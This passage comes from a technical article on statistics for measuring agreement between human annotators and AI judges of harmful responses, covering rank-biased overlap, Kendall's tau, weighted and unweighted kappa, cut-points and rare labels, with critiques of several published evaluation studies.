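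RBO = (1 − p) × [A(1) + p × A(2) + p² × A(3) + …]

The parameter p, between 0 and 1, is the probability that an imaginary reader who starts at the first item moves on from each item to the next. The reader looks at 1 / (1 − p) items on average, or ten if p is 0.9. When p is small, nearly all the weight is on the top of the list, and it spreads more evenly as p grows (Corsi and Urbano, 2024, *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*).

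Because the sum is infinite, a researcher has to assume something about what comes after the last item in a real list. Webber and colleagues defined a base score, a maximum score and an extrapolated score between them. The base score is calculated as if the lists had nothing more in common, and the extrapolated score as if the overlap at the last depth continued forever. According to Corsi and Urbano, researchers normally report the extrapolated score.

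This works well for search results but badly for a handful of responses that both annotators rank in full. At the last depth, two complete rankings of the same items always overlap completely, whatever their order. The extrapolated score then gives full credit for everything after the end of the list, and that part has a weight of p to the power n. With five responses and p = 0.9, 59% of the score is a free gift. For the person and the judge in the example:

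| Version | Score for the example | Average for random orders |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolated RBO, p = 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Extrapolated RBO, p = 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Extrapolated RBO, p = 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Mean overlap (equal weight on depths 1 to 5) | 0.75 | 0.60 |

A reader who sees an RBO of 0.88 and doesn't know the chance value will probably conclude that the two rankings are almost the same. The base score instead makes agreement look too low. *A Flexible Resource for Top-Weighted Comparisons Between Sets and Rankings* (Moffat, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2025) describes software that reports the base and maximum scores as a range. By its formulas, two identical rankings of three responses get a range from 0.52 to 1 when p is 0.9. The base score is that low because it allows for lists that might still differ further down, which is impossible if there are only three responses.

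When lists are drawn from a large pool of items, the RBO score expected by chance is close to 0. Dragnev, in *Average Rank-Biased Overlap between independent rankings*, notes that RBO scores are difficult to interpret without a reference value. He simulated pairs of random lists drawn from 1,000 items and, with p = 0.9, found an average extrapolated score of 0.004 for lists of five and 0.010 for lists of 100. Readers can therefore treat 0 as the chance value for search results with little error, but this would be a serious mistake for three or five fully ranked responses.

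### Ties

Two polite refusals are about equally harmless, so rankings of harm contain many ties. Kendall's tau has two common versions for them. In both, a pair that either annotator ties is neither concordant nor discordant. Tau-a still divides by the number of all pairs, while tau-b divides by

√(pairs the first annotator doesn't tie × pairs the second annotator doesn't tie)

Judge X in the first section ordered twelve of the fifteen pairs as the person did, and the judge and the person both tied the other three. Tau-a is therefore 12/15 = 0.80 and tau-b is 12/√(12 × 12) = 1. Judge Y, with five concordant and five discordant pairs, scores 0 on both versions. If one annotator ties every pair, tau-a is 0 and tau-b is undefined (0/0).

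The short formula above is not exact when there are ties, so a researcher has to calculate rho as Pearson's correlation between average ranks, as in the yes/no example. For judge Y, the short formula gives 0.086 instead of the correct 0. W also uses average ranks, with a correction to the denominator for ties. The person and judge X order the responses identically and get a W of 1 with this correction, but would get 0.914 without it.

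Corsi and Urbano distinguish two meanings of a tie. Statisticians have traditionally assumed that one of the tied items does come first but the annotator can't tell which. Tau-a fits this idea because it equals the average tau over every way of breaking the ties. Kendall intended tau-a for comparing a ranking with a reference, and tau-b for comparing two rankings when neither is the reference. The other meaning is that tied items share a rank, as two athletes can share second place. Webber and colleagues took this view when they extended RBO to ties, and Corsi and Urbano added versions of RBO that correspond to tau-a and tau-b.

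Both ideas apply to harm. An annotator may tie two refusals because they are equally harmless, or two sets of instructions because it isn't clear which is more dangerous. Suppose that the person and the judge both consider a and b equal, and d and e equal:

| Measure | Score when both annotators give the same ties |
|---|---|
| Tau-a | 0.80 |
| Tau-b | 1.00 |
| Mean overlap, averaged over ways of breaking ties | 0.875 |
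| Mean overlap, tied items share a rank | 1.00 |
| Mean overlap, in the style of tau-b | 1.00 |

If the ties are genuine, the annotators agree completely, and the two scores below 1 are misleading. The software that Moffat and colleagues describe averages over ways of breaking ties, so it would give these annotators less than the maximum score.

Breaking ties by an arbitrary rule is worse. If a script sorts tied responses by name, it puts them in the same order in both rankings and adds agreement that wasn't there. Corsi and Urbano compared this method with breaking ties at random. The choice changed RBO by more than rounding error in 10% of comparisons between real search results and in 66% of comparisons between artificial rankings.

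### Forbidding ties

Some studies avoid the problem by not allowing ties, but this adds random disagreement to the rankings. If the two annotators in the last example have to choose, each will order a and b more or less at random, and do the same for d and e. Their tau will be 1.00 a quarter of the time, 0.80 half the time and 0.60 a quarter of the time. The rankings at the start of this section, with a tau of 0.60, could therefore come from two annotators who have the same opinion about all five responses.

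Banning ties lowers tau more on shorter lists. If two annotators agree which of three responses is the worst and find the other two equal, their tau without ties will be 1 half the time and 1/3 half the time, an average of 0.67. If they find all three equal, the average is 0. Averaging over more prompts makes the estimate more precise, but it stays too low.

A rule against ties lowers the score most when only one side has to follow it. If a person must rank three responses without ties and the judge ties two of them, tau-b can't exceed 2/√6 ≈ 0.82.

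### Students and judges ranking the same responses

Atil and colleagues used RBO in their study of students and AI judges. The students, who were taking a graduate course in spring 2024, worked in seventeen pairs. Each pair received its own 60 prompts, sampled from HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations between people and language models. The students ran each prompt through Mistral 7B, MPT 7B and StableLM 7B and ranked the three responses. After cleaning, 984 of the 1,020 prompts remained. Two of the researchers, whom the paper calls experts, also ranked the responses to five prompts from each pair, 85 in total.

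GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B then ranked the same responses, once with a plain prompt and once with a prompt that asked them to explain their reasoning first. These are the RBO scores:

| Pair | 984 prompts, plain | 984 prompts, reasoning first | 85 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students and Sonnet | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Students and GPT-4o | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Students and Llama | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
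| GPT-4o and Sonnet | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o and Llama | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Sonnet and Llama | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Experts and students | – | – | 0.66 |
| Experts and Sonnet | – | – | 0.57 |
| Experts and GPT-4o | – | – | 0.50 |
| Experts and Llama | – | – | 0.44 |

Asking for reasoning changed the agreement scores between judges and students by no more than 0.02. The judges came from three different companies, so a shared developer can't explain why they agreed more with one another than with the students. Atil and colleagues conclude that language models don't rank harm as well as people do. All three judges are 2024 models that newer ones have long since replaced, so this result doesn't show how well current judges rank harm.

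Even for 2024, the comparison with people is less clear than the paper's conclusion suggests. The paper states that the students were closer to the experts than to the models, but the students scored 0.67 with Sonnet and 0.66 with the experts. A difference of 0.01 on 85 prompts is too small to be meaningful, so Sonnet matched the students about as well as the experts did. Sonnet agreed less with the experts (0.57) than the students did (0.66). Whether Sonnet was as good as a person therefore depends on whether the students or the experts are the reference.

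The 0.66 is also the study's only measure of agreement between people. The study has no score between independent students, because no two student pairs ranked the same prompts and the members of a pair could decide on their rankings together. The students knew that part of their grade depended on how well a sample of their rankings matched those of two graders. This gave them a reason to guess how the graders would rank the prompts, which may have raised their agreement with the experts.

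### The missing chance value

An RBO of 0.57 may be good or bad, depending on what random rankings would have scored. The paper doesn't give that score in its main text or appendices, and readers can't calculate it from the published description.

Suppose first that the annotators ranked all three responses and that the score is the mean overlap. Random rankings would then score 0.67 on average, and a complete reversal would get the lowest possible score, 0.50. All the scores between judges and students on the full dataset would be below chance. GPT-4o is unlikely to have ranked harm worse than chance, so the zeros for harmless responses probably lowered the scores.

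If the researchers left the zeros out of the rankings, the chance value depends on how many responses the annotators found harmful. When both annotators list one of the three responses at random, they choose the same one a third of the time, so the chance value is 0.33. When both list two, it is 0.50. The students found 49% to 61% of each model's responses harmful, or roughly 1.7 responses per prompt. The chance value would then be between 0.33 and 0.50, so a score of 0.57 would be better than chance, but not by much.

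The treatment of zeros can change a single score enormously. Take a prompt for which the students ranked the responses 1, 2, 3 and the judge labelled all three 0:

| Treatment of the judge's zeros | Mean overlap |
|---|---|
| Unranked | 0 |
| Tied, averaged over ways of breaking ties | 0.67 |
| Tied, sharing a rank | 0.77 |
| Tied, in the style of tau-b | 0.80 |

If the judge finds nothing harmful, its similarity to the students could therefore be anything from 0 to 0.80. When the students and the judge both give three zeros, the two lists are empty, and the researcher must either count this as perfect agreement or drop the prompt.

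The students were not allowed to give ties, but the judges' prompts contain no such rule. Some of the disagreement between students and judges may therefore come from the instructions. Agreement scores between judges would be less affected, because all the judges worked from the same prompts.

### Did the labels rule out tau and alpha?

Atil and colleagues chose RBO because the meaning of a 1 depends on the other labels for the same prompt. They argue that this rules out Pearson's correlation, rank correlations and Krippendorff's alpha.

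The argument is right for any statistic that pools labels from different prompts. A 1 from one prompt and a 1 from another may describe very different responses, so correlating all 2,952 labels as one list makes no sense. Alpha on the raw labels fails for the same reason. If the students label three responses 1, 2, 3 and the judge labels them 0, 0, 1, none of the labels match, although both rank the third response worst.

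But the argument doesn't apply to a tau computed separately for each prompt. Within a prompt, a higher label always means a more harmful response, whether the labels are 1, 2, 3 or 0, 0, 1, and tau uses only this order. In the example, the judge agrees with the students on two pairs and ties the third, so tau-b is 2/√6 = 0.82. The researchers could have averaged tau over the prompts and compared the result with a chance value of 0. Tau-b is undefined when an annotator gives three zeros, but RBO also has trouble with those prompts.

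Like tau, RBO needs a consistent order within each prompt, so a change in the meaning of "1" between prompts is no reason to prefer RBO. The paper also gives a better reason, which is that RBO accepts lists with unranked items. But the single score then combines agreement on which responses are harmful with agreement on how to order the harmful ones.

The researchers could easily have measured agreement on the threshold and on the order separately. The line between 0 and everything else is absolute, so they could have converted the labels to yes/no and calculated alpha or kappa, then used tau-b for the order. The distinction matters for the paper's main finding because all three judges found fewer harmful responses than the students did. If a judge agrees with the students on the order but has a higher threshold for harm, its RBO with the students will be low, while its RBO with another lenient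 judge may be high. The scores between judges (0.69 to 0.79) and between judges and students (0.52 to 0.61) fit this explanation at least as well as they fit a disagreement about which response is worse.

The objection to pooled labels also applies to the average labels that Atil and colleagues report, which are 1.01 for both Mistral and MPT and 0.80 for StableLM. If a harmful response gets a 1 when it is the only harmful one and a 3 when two milder ones accompany it, a model's average depends partly on the other two models' responses. The share of responses labelled harmful, which is 49% for StableLM and 58% and 61% for the others, doesn't have this problem.

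### The parameter p and the top of the harm scale

Under the formula, a higher p gives less importance to the top of the ranking, although Atil and colleagues write that it gives more. With p = 0.5, the first three depths have weights of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.125, while with p = 0.99 their weights are all about 0.01. The researchers set p close to 1 "so each label value is equally important". This suits their aim but contradicts their description, so the mistake seems to be only in the wording.

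The published scores of 0.44 to 0.79 don't fit either the extrapolated or the base version of RBO at p = 0.99. With three ranked responses, the extrapolated score is never below 0.985, even if one order is the reverse of the other, and the base score is never above about 0.11, even if the orders are identical. The researchers must have used something like the plain mean overlap, or handled the zeros in a way that changed the lists. The paper gives neither the exact p nor the version of RBO.

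Even when every depth has equal weight, responses nearer the top of a list count more, because the first response counts at every depth and the last only at the final one. The score can therefore depend on whether the list starts with the most or the least harmful response, which the paper doesn't specify. Its labels run from 1 for the least harmful response to 3 for the most, so a program that treats "1" as first place would put the least harmful response on top. Suppose two annotators agree on which of three responses is least harmful but rank the other two in opposite orders. Their mean overlap is 0.83 if the list starts with the least harmful response and 0.67 if it starts with the most harmful. Tau is 1/3 in both cases.

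The difference is larger if responses rated 0 are left out of the ranking. When the students rate three responses 1, 2 and 3 and the judge rates them 0, 0 and 1, the judge's list contains only the third response. The overlap between the two lists is averaged over depths 1, 2 and 3. If the lists start with the most harmful response, the third response is at the top of the students' list, and the mean overlap is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3 = 0.61. If they start with the least harmful, it is at the bottom, and the mean is (0 + 0 + 1/3) / 3 = 0.11.

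Only the first of these makes sense. RBO treats any item missing from a list as if it came after the items on it, and harmless responses come after harmful ones only if the list starts with the most harmful. A safety team would want that order anyway, since missing the worst response is usually a more serious error than misplacing the mildest.

### Rankings by counsellors and AI judges

A more recent study allows a direct comparison with agreement between people, although it measures quality, not harm. In *From "Help" to Helpful*, Steigerwald and Albrecht (2026) had eleven language models write short subject lines for 23 German counselling emails that experienced counsellors had invented for the study. Five counselling professionals and four OpenAI models (o1-preview, o1, o3 and o4-mini) assessed the 253 subject lines. For each email, they sorted the eleven lines into Good, Fair and Poor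 and then ranked those within each group, because ranking all eleven at once had proved too difficult for the people.

| Pairs of assessors | Mean tau | Lowest and highest tau |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.54 | 0.48 to 0.66 |
| A person and a model | 0.54 | 0.47 to 0.61 |
| Two models | 0.68 | 0.62 to 0.71 |

Tau averages 0 for random rankings, so these figures are easier to interpret than the RBO scores. Ignoring ties, two people ordered about 77% of pairs the same way, as did a person and a model, while two models ordered 84% the same way. The Good, Fair and Poor labels showed the same pattern, with an average rho of 0.69 between people, 0.69 between people and models, and 0.78 between models.

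As in the student study, the models agreed with one another more than with people. The score between people is a reasonable benchmark for the models' agreement with people, because a model can hardly be expected to agree with a counsellor more often than another counsellor does. All four models came from one company, so their higher agreement with one another may reflect a shared bias.

The scores overstate how well the models agree with people, though. Krippendorff's alpha for the nine assessors was at first below 0.667, a common minimum, so Steigerwald and Albrecht kept only the lines that at least six assessors had put in the same group. This raised alpha to 0.70 but removed 116 of the 253 lines. The filter removed any line that all five counsellors put in one group and all four models put in another, because neither group had six votes. The researchers then measured agreement between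 people and models only on the lines that remained.

The requirement to rank every subject line, however, probably lowered tau for everyone. Eight of the eleven models were really four models, each at two levels of compression, and the two versions of a model may often have written nearly the same line. The assessors still had to rank one above the other.

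## How the number of label levels changes the score

An agreement score can change with the number of levels on the scale even if nobody changes their mind about any response. Suppose a person and a judge each rate 100 responses from 0 (not harmful) to 3 (very harmful):

| | Judge: 0 | Judge: 1 | Judge: 2 | Judge: 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person: 0 | 50 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 60 |
| Person: 1 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 20 |
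| Person: 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 13 |
| Person: 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 57 | 21 | 14 | 8 | 100 |

They give the same label to 67 responses, and Cohen's kappa is 0.44. Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, is 0.60 with linear weights and 0.74 with quadratic weights. A researcher can also turn the ratings into yes/no labels by choosing a cut-point, the lowest level that counts as harmful:

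| Cut-point | Both: harmful | Only the judge | Only the person | Neither | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 10 | 7 | 50 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 14 | 8 | 6 | 72 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 89 | 0.93 | 0.50 |

The same ratings could give a score of 0.74 or 0.44, so a team could choose which to report depending on whether it wanted to promote or criticise this judge. As the cut-point rises, raw agreement rises but kappa falls, partly because few responses reach the higher levels, so most matches on "not harmful" would occur by chance.

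### More levels, more near misses

Kappa is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreements to those expected by chance. At cut-point 1, the person and the judge disagree on 17 responses, and chance would produce 48.6 disagreements, so kappa is 1 − 17/48.6 = 0.65. On the full scale, they disagree on 33, and chance would produce 59.2, so kappa is 0.44. Kappa is lower on the full scale because the extra levels nearly double the observed disagreements but increase the expected ones by only about a fifth.

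All 16 additional disagreements are about how harmful a response is, not whether it is harmful, so a yes/no question would have missed them. Both annotators consider the same 33 responses harmful, but they give the same level to only 17 of them. Most disagreements on the full scale are small. Of the 33 disagreements in total, 28 are one level apart and five are two levels apart.

### Penalties and the number of levels

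Weights raise kappa when the annotators' disagreements are smaller than random ones would be. The exact relation is

1 − weighted kappa = (1 − kappa) × (average penalty per observed disagreement) / (average penalty per chance disagreement)

In the example, the average linear penalty is 1.15 for an observed disagreement and 1.62 for a chance disagreement. With quadratic weights, the averages are 1.45 and 3.14, so the observed disagreements look even milder relative to chance. In the first section, weighting made judge Y's errors look more severe, because both were larger than the average chance disagreement.

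Brenner and Kliebsch (1996), in *Dependence of Weighted Kappa Coefficients on the Number of Categories*, found that quadratic kappa should rise with the number of levels under a broad variety of conditions, while linear kappa appears less sensitive. Merging neighbouring levels in the example shows the same pattern:

| Levels kept apart | Unweighted | Linear | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
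| 0, 1, 2–3 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 0, 1–2, 3 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 0–1, 2, 3 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Average of the three yes/no versions | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Going from two levels to four lowers unweighted kappa, raises quadratic kappa and hardly affects linear kappa. This happens because a one-level miss covers a smaller part of a longer scale. With quadratic weights, a one-level miss gets the maximum penalty on a yes/no scale, a ninth of the maximum on four levels and a sixteenth on five. A quadratic kappa of 0.74 on four levels therefore doesn't show better agreement than a kappa of 0.65 on yes/no labels.

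Brenner and Kliebsch add that quadratic kappa equals Pearson's correlation under certain conditions. Here, quadratic kappa (0.742) is very close to the correlation (0.744) because the person and the judge have similar average ratings and spreads. Quadratic weights make sense if a few large errors would do much more damage than many small ones, but they are a poor choice if a one-level error can decide whether a user sees the response.

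### Linear kappa as an average over cut-points

With linear weights, the penalty for a disagreement is the number of cut-points between the two labels, one for a one-level disagreement and two for a two-level disagreement. The disagreements at the three cut-points therefore add up to the total linear penalty, 17 + 14 + 7 = 38.

Warrens (2011), in *Cohen's linearly weighted kappa is a weighted average of 2x2 kappas*, builds on a proof by Vanbelle and Albert that the same holds for the expected penalties. It follows that linear kappa is an average of the yes/no kappas, in which each cut-point's weight is its expected disagreement:

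(0.486 × 0.650 + 0.332 × 0.578 + 0.139 × 0.496) / (0.486 + 0.332 + 0.139) = 0.60

Cut-point 1 has about half of the total weight, and cut-point 3 has less than 15%. Expected disagreement is highest when each annotator puts about half the responses on each side of a cut-point, so linear kappa depends mostly on the cut-points near the middle of the data. If a developer blocks only level 3, the linear kappa of 0.60 mostly measures agreement on distinctions that don't affect what the filter blocks.

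An average can also hide serious disagreement at one cut-point. Warrens gives the example of two pathologists who classified 118 tissue slides on a five-level scale from negative to invasive cancer. Their linear kappa was 0.65, but their kappa for whether a cancer had begun to invade the surrounding tissue was only 0.46. The first pathologist classified 28 slides as invasive, and the second classified 10 of those 28 as invasive and no others. A hospital using the second pathologist's threshold would treat 18 patients differently from one using the first's.

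### When merging levels raises kappa

Merging two levels removes the disagreements between them, but it also makes the remaining labels easier to match by chance. Kappa rises if the two levels account for a larger share of the observed disagreements than of the expected ones. An equivalent test is to divide observed by expected disagreements for the pair and compare the result with the ratio for the whole table, which is 33/59.2 = 0.56 in the example:

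| Levels merged | Disagreements between them | Expected by chance | Ratio | Kappa after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 14 | 24.00 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| 1 and 2 | 9 | 5.53 | 1.63 | 0.55 |
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 2.02 | 2.48 | 0.51 |
| 0 and 2 | 3 | 15.81 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 3.07 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| 0 and 3 | 0 | 8.79 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

Merging any one of the four pairs of levels with ratios above 0.56 raises kappa from 0.44, and merging either of the other two pairs lowers it. Merging levels 1 and 2 raises kappa most because the annotators barely distinguish them. On the 22 responses that both annotators placed at 1 or 2, kappa for the choice between those levels is only 0.17.

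In *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories*, Warrens (2010) uses this test from earlier work by Schouten to prove that almost any table with at least three categories contains a pair of categories whose merger raises kappa and another pair whose merger lowers it. In data on the occupations of 3,500 British fathers and sons, kappa is 0.18 with five categories. Repeated merging can raise it to 0.41 or lower it to −0.28, depending on which categories the researcher combines.

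Merging "not harmful" with "very harmful" makes no sense on an ordered scale, and ruling out such mergers excludes many of those that lower kappa. But merging neighbouring levels can lower it too. If levels 1 and 2 are already merged, adding level 0 reduces kappa from 0.55 to 0.50. The effect on linear kappa is simpler, because merging two neighbours just removes one cut-point from the average. Merging 2 with 3 removes the weakest cut-point and raises linear kappa to 0.62, while merging 0 with 1 removes the strongest and lowers it to 0.55.

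Some coefficients include the number of levels in their formula, such as S, which Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein introduced in 1954. As James explains, S assumes that every label is equally likely by chance, so its expected agreement is 1/4 on a four-level scale and 1/2 on a yes/no scale. Raw agreement of 67% gives an S of 0.56 with four levels but only 0.34 with two. *The effect of combining categories on Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's S* (2012) shows that some merger always raises S as well, and that combining categories with a lot of disagreement between them is the way to find one. Merging 0 with 1 in the example raises S from 0.560 to 0.715, while merging 0 with 3 lowers it to 0.505.

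Warrens warns against merging categories on statistical criteria alone, because the merged categories may no longer make sense. In the example, merging levels 1 and 2 gives the highest three-level kappa, but if the policy is to block responses at level 2 and above, the merged scale no longer separates the responses to block from those to allow. Confusion between the two levels would be better treated as a sign that their definitions need rewriting.

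### A five-level judge and yes/no experts

A cut-point is also needed when the judge gives levels and people give verdicts. If the judge's cut-point is lower than the level at which people start calling responses harmful, the score will be low even if the judge ranks the responses well. In the 100-response example, suppose the person calls only levels 2 and 3 harmful, but the researcher counts the judge's level 1 and above as harmful. The judge then flags 19 of the 20 harmful responses, but also 24 that the person considers harmless. Kappa is 0.45, compared with 0.58 when the judge's cut-point is 2.

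*MHSafeEval*, which tests AI counsellors with simulated clients, used this kind of comparison. Its judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored dialogues from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted level 2 and above as harmful. Two experts gave yes/no verdicts on the same dialogues. The counts below follow from the percentages in the paper, and the last row treats a dialogue as harmful only if both experts did:

| Compared with | Both: harmful | Only the judge | Only the expert(s) | Neither | Raw agreement | Kappa |
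|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 75 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| Second expert | 63 | 14 | 4 | 9 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Both experts | 59 | 16 | 3 | 8 | 0.78 | 0.34 |

The gap between raw agreement and kappa is large because nearly all the dialogues are harmful. The cut-point is a separate problem, because the judge's prompt describes level 2 as "Minimal Concern" while the paper counts level 2 and above as a clinically significant failure. An expert could reasonably see minimal cause for concern in a dialogue and still answer "not harmful".

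The second expert's verdicts fit this explanation, since only the judge flagged the dialogue in 14 of their 18 disagreements. It doesn't fit the first expert's verdicts, because there the judge missed slightly more harmful dialogues than it wrongly flagged. Raising the cut-point to 3 would probably improve agreement with the second expert and might worsen it with the first. The researchers say the false alarms are near the bottom of the scale, but checking the effect of a different cut-point would require the experts' verdicts at each of the five levels.

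The choice of cut-point also affects the paper's main results. Its reported success rates for attacks against the eight AI counsellors range from 91% to 99.7%, where success means reaching level 2. The attacker stopped refining a dialogue once it reached that level, so recounting the stored dialogues at cut-point 3 would give too low a success rate, because some of the attacks that stopped at level 2 could have gone further.

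The researchers had a second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reassess the counsellors' replies to check for favouritism towards related models. At the same cut-point, the two judges agreed on 41% to 62% of replies, depending on the counsellor. The paper attributes the disagreement to real differences in how the counsellors behave. That could explain why agreement varies between counsellors, but not why it is so low for all of them. One judge may score replies a level lower than the other, as judge X did in the first section. Agreement at a single cut-point can't distinguish this from disagreement about which replies are worse.

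### Weights on labels that have no order

Weighted kappa needs an order, and safety labels don't always have one. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicSafe*, used GPT-4o to label 60,000 responses in twelve South Asian languages as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. Eighteen bilingual annotators checked 3,000 of the labels. The researchers acknowledge that the four labels are not strictly ordered, but they arranged them as unsafe, ambiguous, refusal, safe in order to calculate weighted kappas. These are the results for four of the nine prompt categories:

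| Prompt category | Unweighted | Linear | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation or conspiracy | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Gender and caste discrimination | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Offensive or hate speech | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Harmless control prompts | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Average of all nine categories | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri report a weighted average of 0.67, slightly higher than their category figures yield. They take the increase from 0.64 as a sign that many disagreements between GPT-4o and people come from borderline cases.

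The increase is too small to support the borderline explanation. The relation between weighted and unweighted kappa implies that the average quadratic penalty per disagreement was about 94% of what random labels would produce. It was 46% in the 100-response example, where most disagreements are near misses. The borderline explanation is more plausible for misinformation, at about 70%. The figure for hate speech is about 114%, so those disagreements were farther apart on the chosen order than random ones would be.

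The order of the labels is also debatable. It puts "ambiguous" one step from "unsafe" but two steps from "safe", so with quadratic weights, confusing "ambiguous" with "safe" is penalised four times as heavily as confusing it with "unsafe". Swapping "ambiguous" and "refusal" in the order would change the score even if every response kept the same label. The annotation guidelines also allow a clear and appropriate refusal to count as safe, so a polite refusal could correctly receive either label. Whether GPT-4o recognises unsafe responses could be measured with a kappa for "unsafe" against the other three labels combined, which requires no assumption about order.

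### Asking the judge to use a different scale

Merging levels after annotation doesn't show how annotators would have scored on a different scale. To test this, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students and six language models score the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Twenty-five of the items came from ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written text for detecting hate speech.

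The researchers averaged the students' scores and the models' scores for each item and compared the two averages using the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). The ICC is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items rather than from differences between raters or random error. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls if one group gives consistently higher scores than the other.

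| Scale | ICC, all 150 items | ICC, ToxiGen items |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.862 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.832 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.834 |

Li and colleagues conclude that people and models agree best on the 0–5 scale, but they allowed fractions on all three scales to isolate the effect of the numeric range. A student who gave 3.5 out of 5 could give 7 out of 10 or 70 out of 100, so the number of levels was practically the same. To test the effect of the number of levels, they would have had to require whole numbers and define each level.

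The advantage of 0–5 is uncertain even as a result about numeric range. The best and worst scales differ by 0.048, which is less than the variation one judge showed when only the temperature changed, a setting that controls how random the output is. Gemini 2.5 Flash's ICC on the 0–100 scale ranged from 0.704 to 0.784 across temperatures. Averaging six models should reduce such noise, but the students' ratings also affected the result. The ICC between the models and the six male students fell from 0.839 on the 0–5 scale to 0.751 on the 0–10 scale, while for the six female students it fell only from 0.831 to 0.805. The men also agreed less with one another on the 0–10 scale, so much of the drop on that scale may come from how those six men used it.

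The best scale also depended on the task. The 0–100 scale did best for judging whether two sentences have the same meaning, and 0–10 did best for rating answers to open-ended questions. On ToxiGen, the models' scores hardly changed with the scale. After conversion to a common range, the ICC among each model's three sets of scores averaged 0.949, compared with 0.740 for the open-ended questions. Changing the numeric range therefore seems to matter little for toxicity, and the researcher's choice of weights or cut-point could easily matter more.

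### What to report

A study that uses a severity scale should report the number of levels, their definitions and the instructions given to each annotator, including whether fractions were allowed. If it reports a weighted kappa, it should name the weights and explain why they suit the intended use. Otherwise, a kappa of 0.74 could mean near-perfect yes/no agreement on an easy dataset or a quadratically weighted score on data where a third of the labels differ.

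The full table of counts, with one row for each of the person's labels and one column for each of the judge's, is the most useful thing to publish. Readers can use the sixteen counts at the start of this section to calculate every kappa discussed here and choose the cut-point that matches their own policy. The table also shows which levels the annotators confuse. James recommends reporting such patterns of disagreement together with confidence intervals. With only 100 responses, the 95% interval for the unweighted kappa of 0.44 is about 0.29 to 0.60, using a standard approximation.

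Researchers should also state whether they chose the cut-point before seeing the agreement scores. If they tried all three cut-points in the example and reported only the best, readers would see 0.65, although the agreement for a filter that blocks only level 3 would be 0.50. Researchers can legitimately adjust the judge's cut-point to match people, but they should choose it on one set of responses and report the agreement on another.

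## When harmful items are rare

In the previous example, kappa was lowest at the cut-point that few responses reached. Rarity can lower kappa even if the judge is as good as before. Suppose a judge always catches 80% of harmful responses and clears 95% of harmless ones. Here are its results on four sets of 1,000 responses, with a person's labels as the reference:

| Harmful responses | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Raw agreement | Kappa | Share of flags that are right |
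|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 100 | 25 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 94% |
| 200 | 160 | 40 | 40 | 0.920 | 0.75 | 80% |
| 100 | 80 | 20 | 45 | 0.935 | 0.68 | 64% |
| 20 | 16 | 4 | 49 | 0.947 | 0.36 | 25% |

Krippendorff's alpha falls too, from 0.75 in the first row to 0.35 in the last. In the last row, the person flags 2% of responses and the judge flags 6.5%. Two annotators flagging at random at those rates would agree on 91.8% of responses, so agreement can exceed chance by at most 8.2 points. The person and the judge exceed it by 2.9 points, which gives a kappa of 0.36.

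In 1990, Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti called this combination of high agreement and low kappa a paradox. Whether kappa is wrong here depends on what the reader wants to know. The judge is no worse at recognising harm than it was in the first row, but three out of four of its flags are now false alarms, which matters to a reviewer who has to read everything it flags.

Some demonstrations of the paradox change how well the raters agree on the rare label, as well as how rare it is. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* uses a study in which two examiners gave 60 eyes a verdict of "breeding yes" or "breeding no". They agreed on 53, of which 52 were "yes", and kappa was 0.18. The article then splits the 53 matches almost evenly between the two verdicts, and kappa rises to 0.77 with the same raw agreement of 88%. But in the original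 data, both examiners said "no" to only one of the eight eyes that got a "no" from at least one of them. In the altered data, both said "no" to 26 out of 33. Agreement on "no" is much better in the altered data, so kappa should be higher.

### Two flags each

Rare labels also make kappa unstable. Suppose two annotators each flag 2 of 100 responses:

| Flags in common | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Agreement on the harmful label |
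|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | −0.02 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last column is twice the number of shared flags divided by the total number of flags from both annotators. If one annotator is the reference, this is the F1 score. Responses that both annotators cleared don't enter the calculation, so having many of them can't raise the score.

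A single response flagged by both raters is enough to raise kappa from below chance to 0.49. With so few harmful responses, no agreement coefficient can separate a useless judge from a moderately good one.

### Gwet's AC1 and AC2

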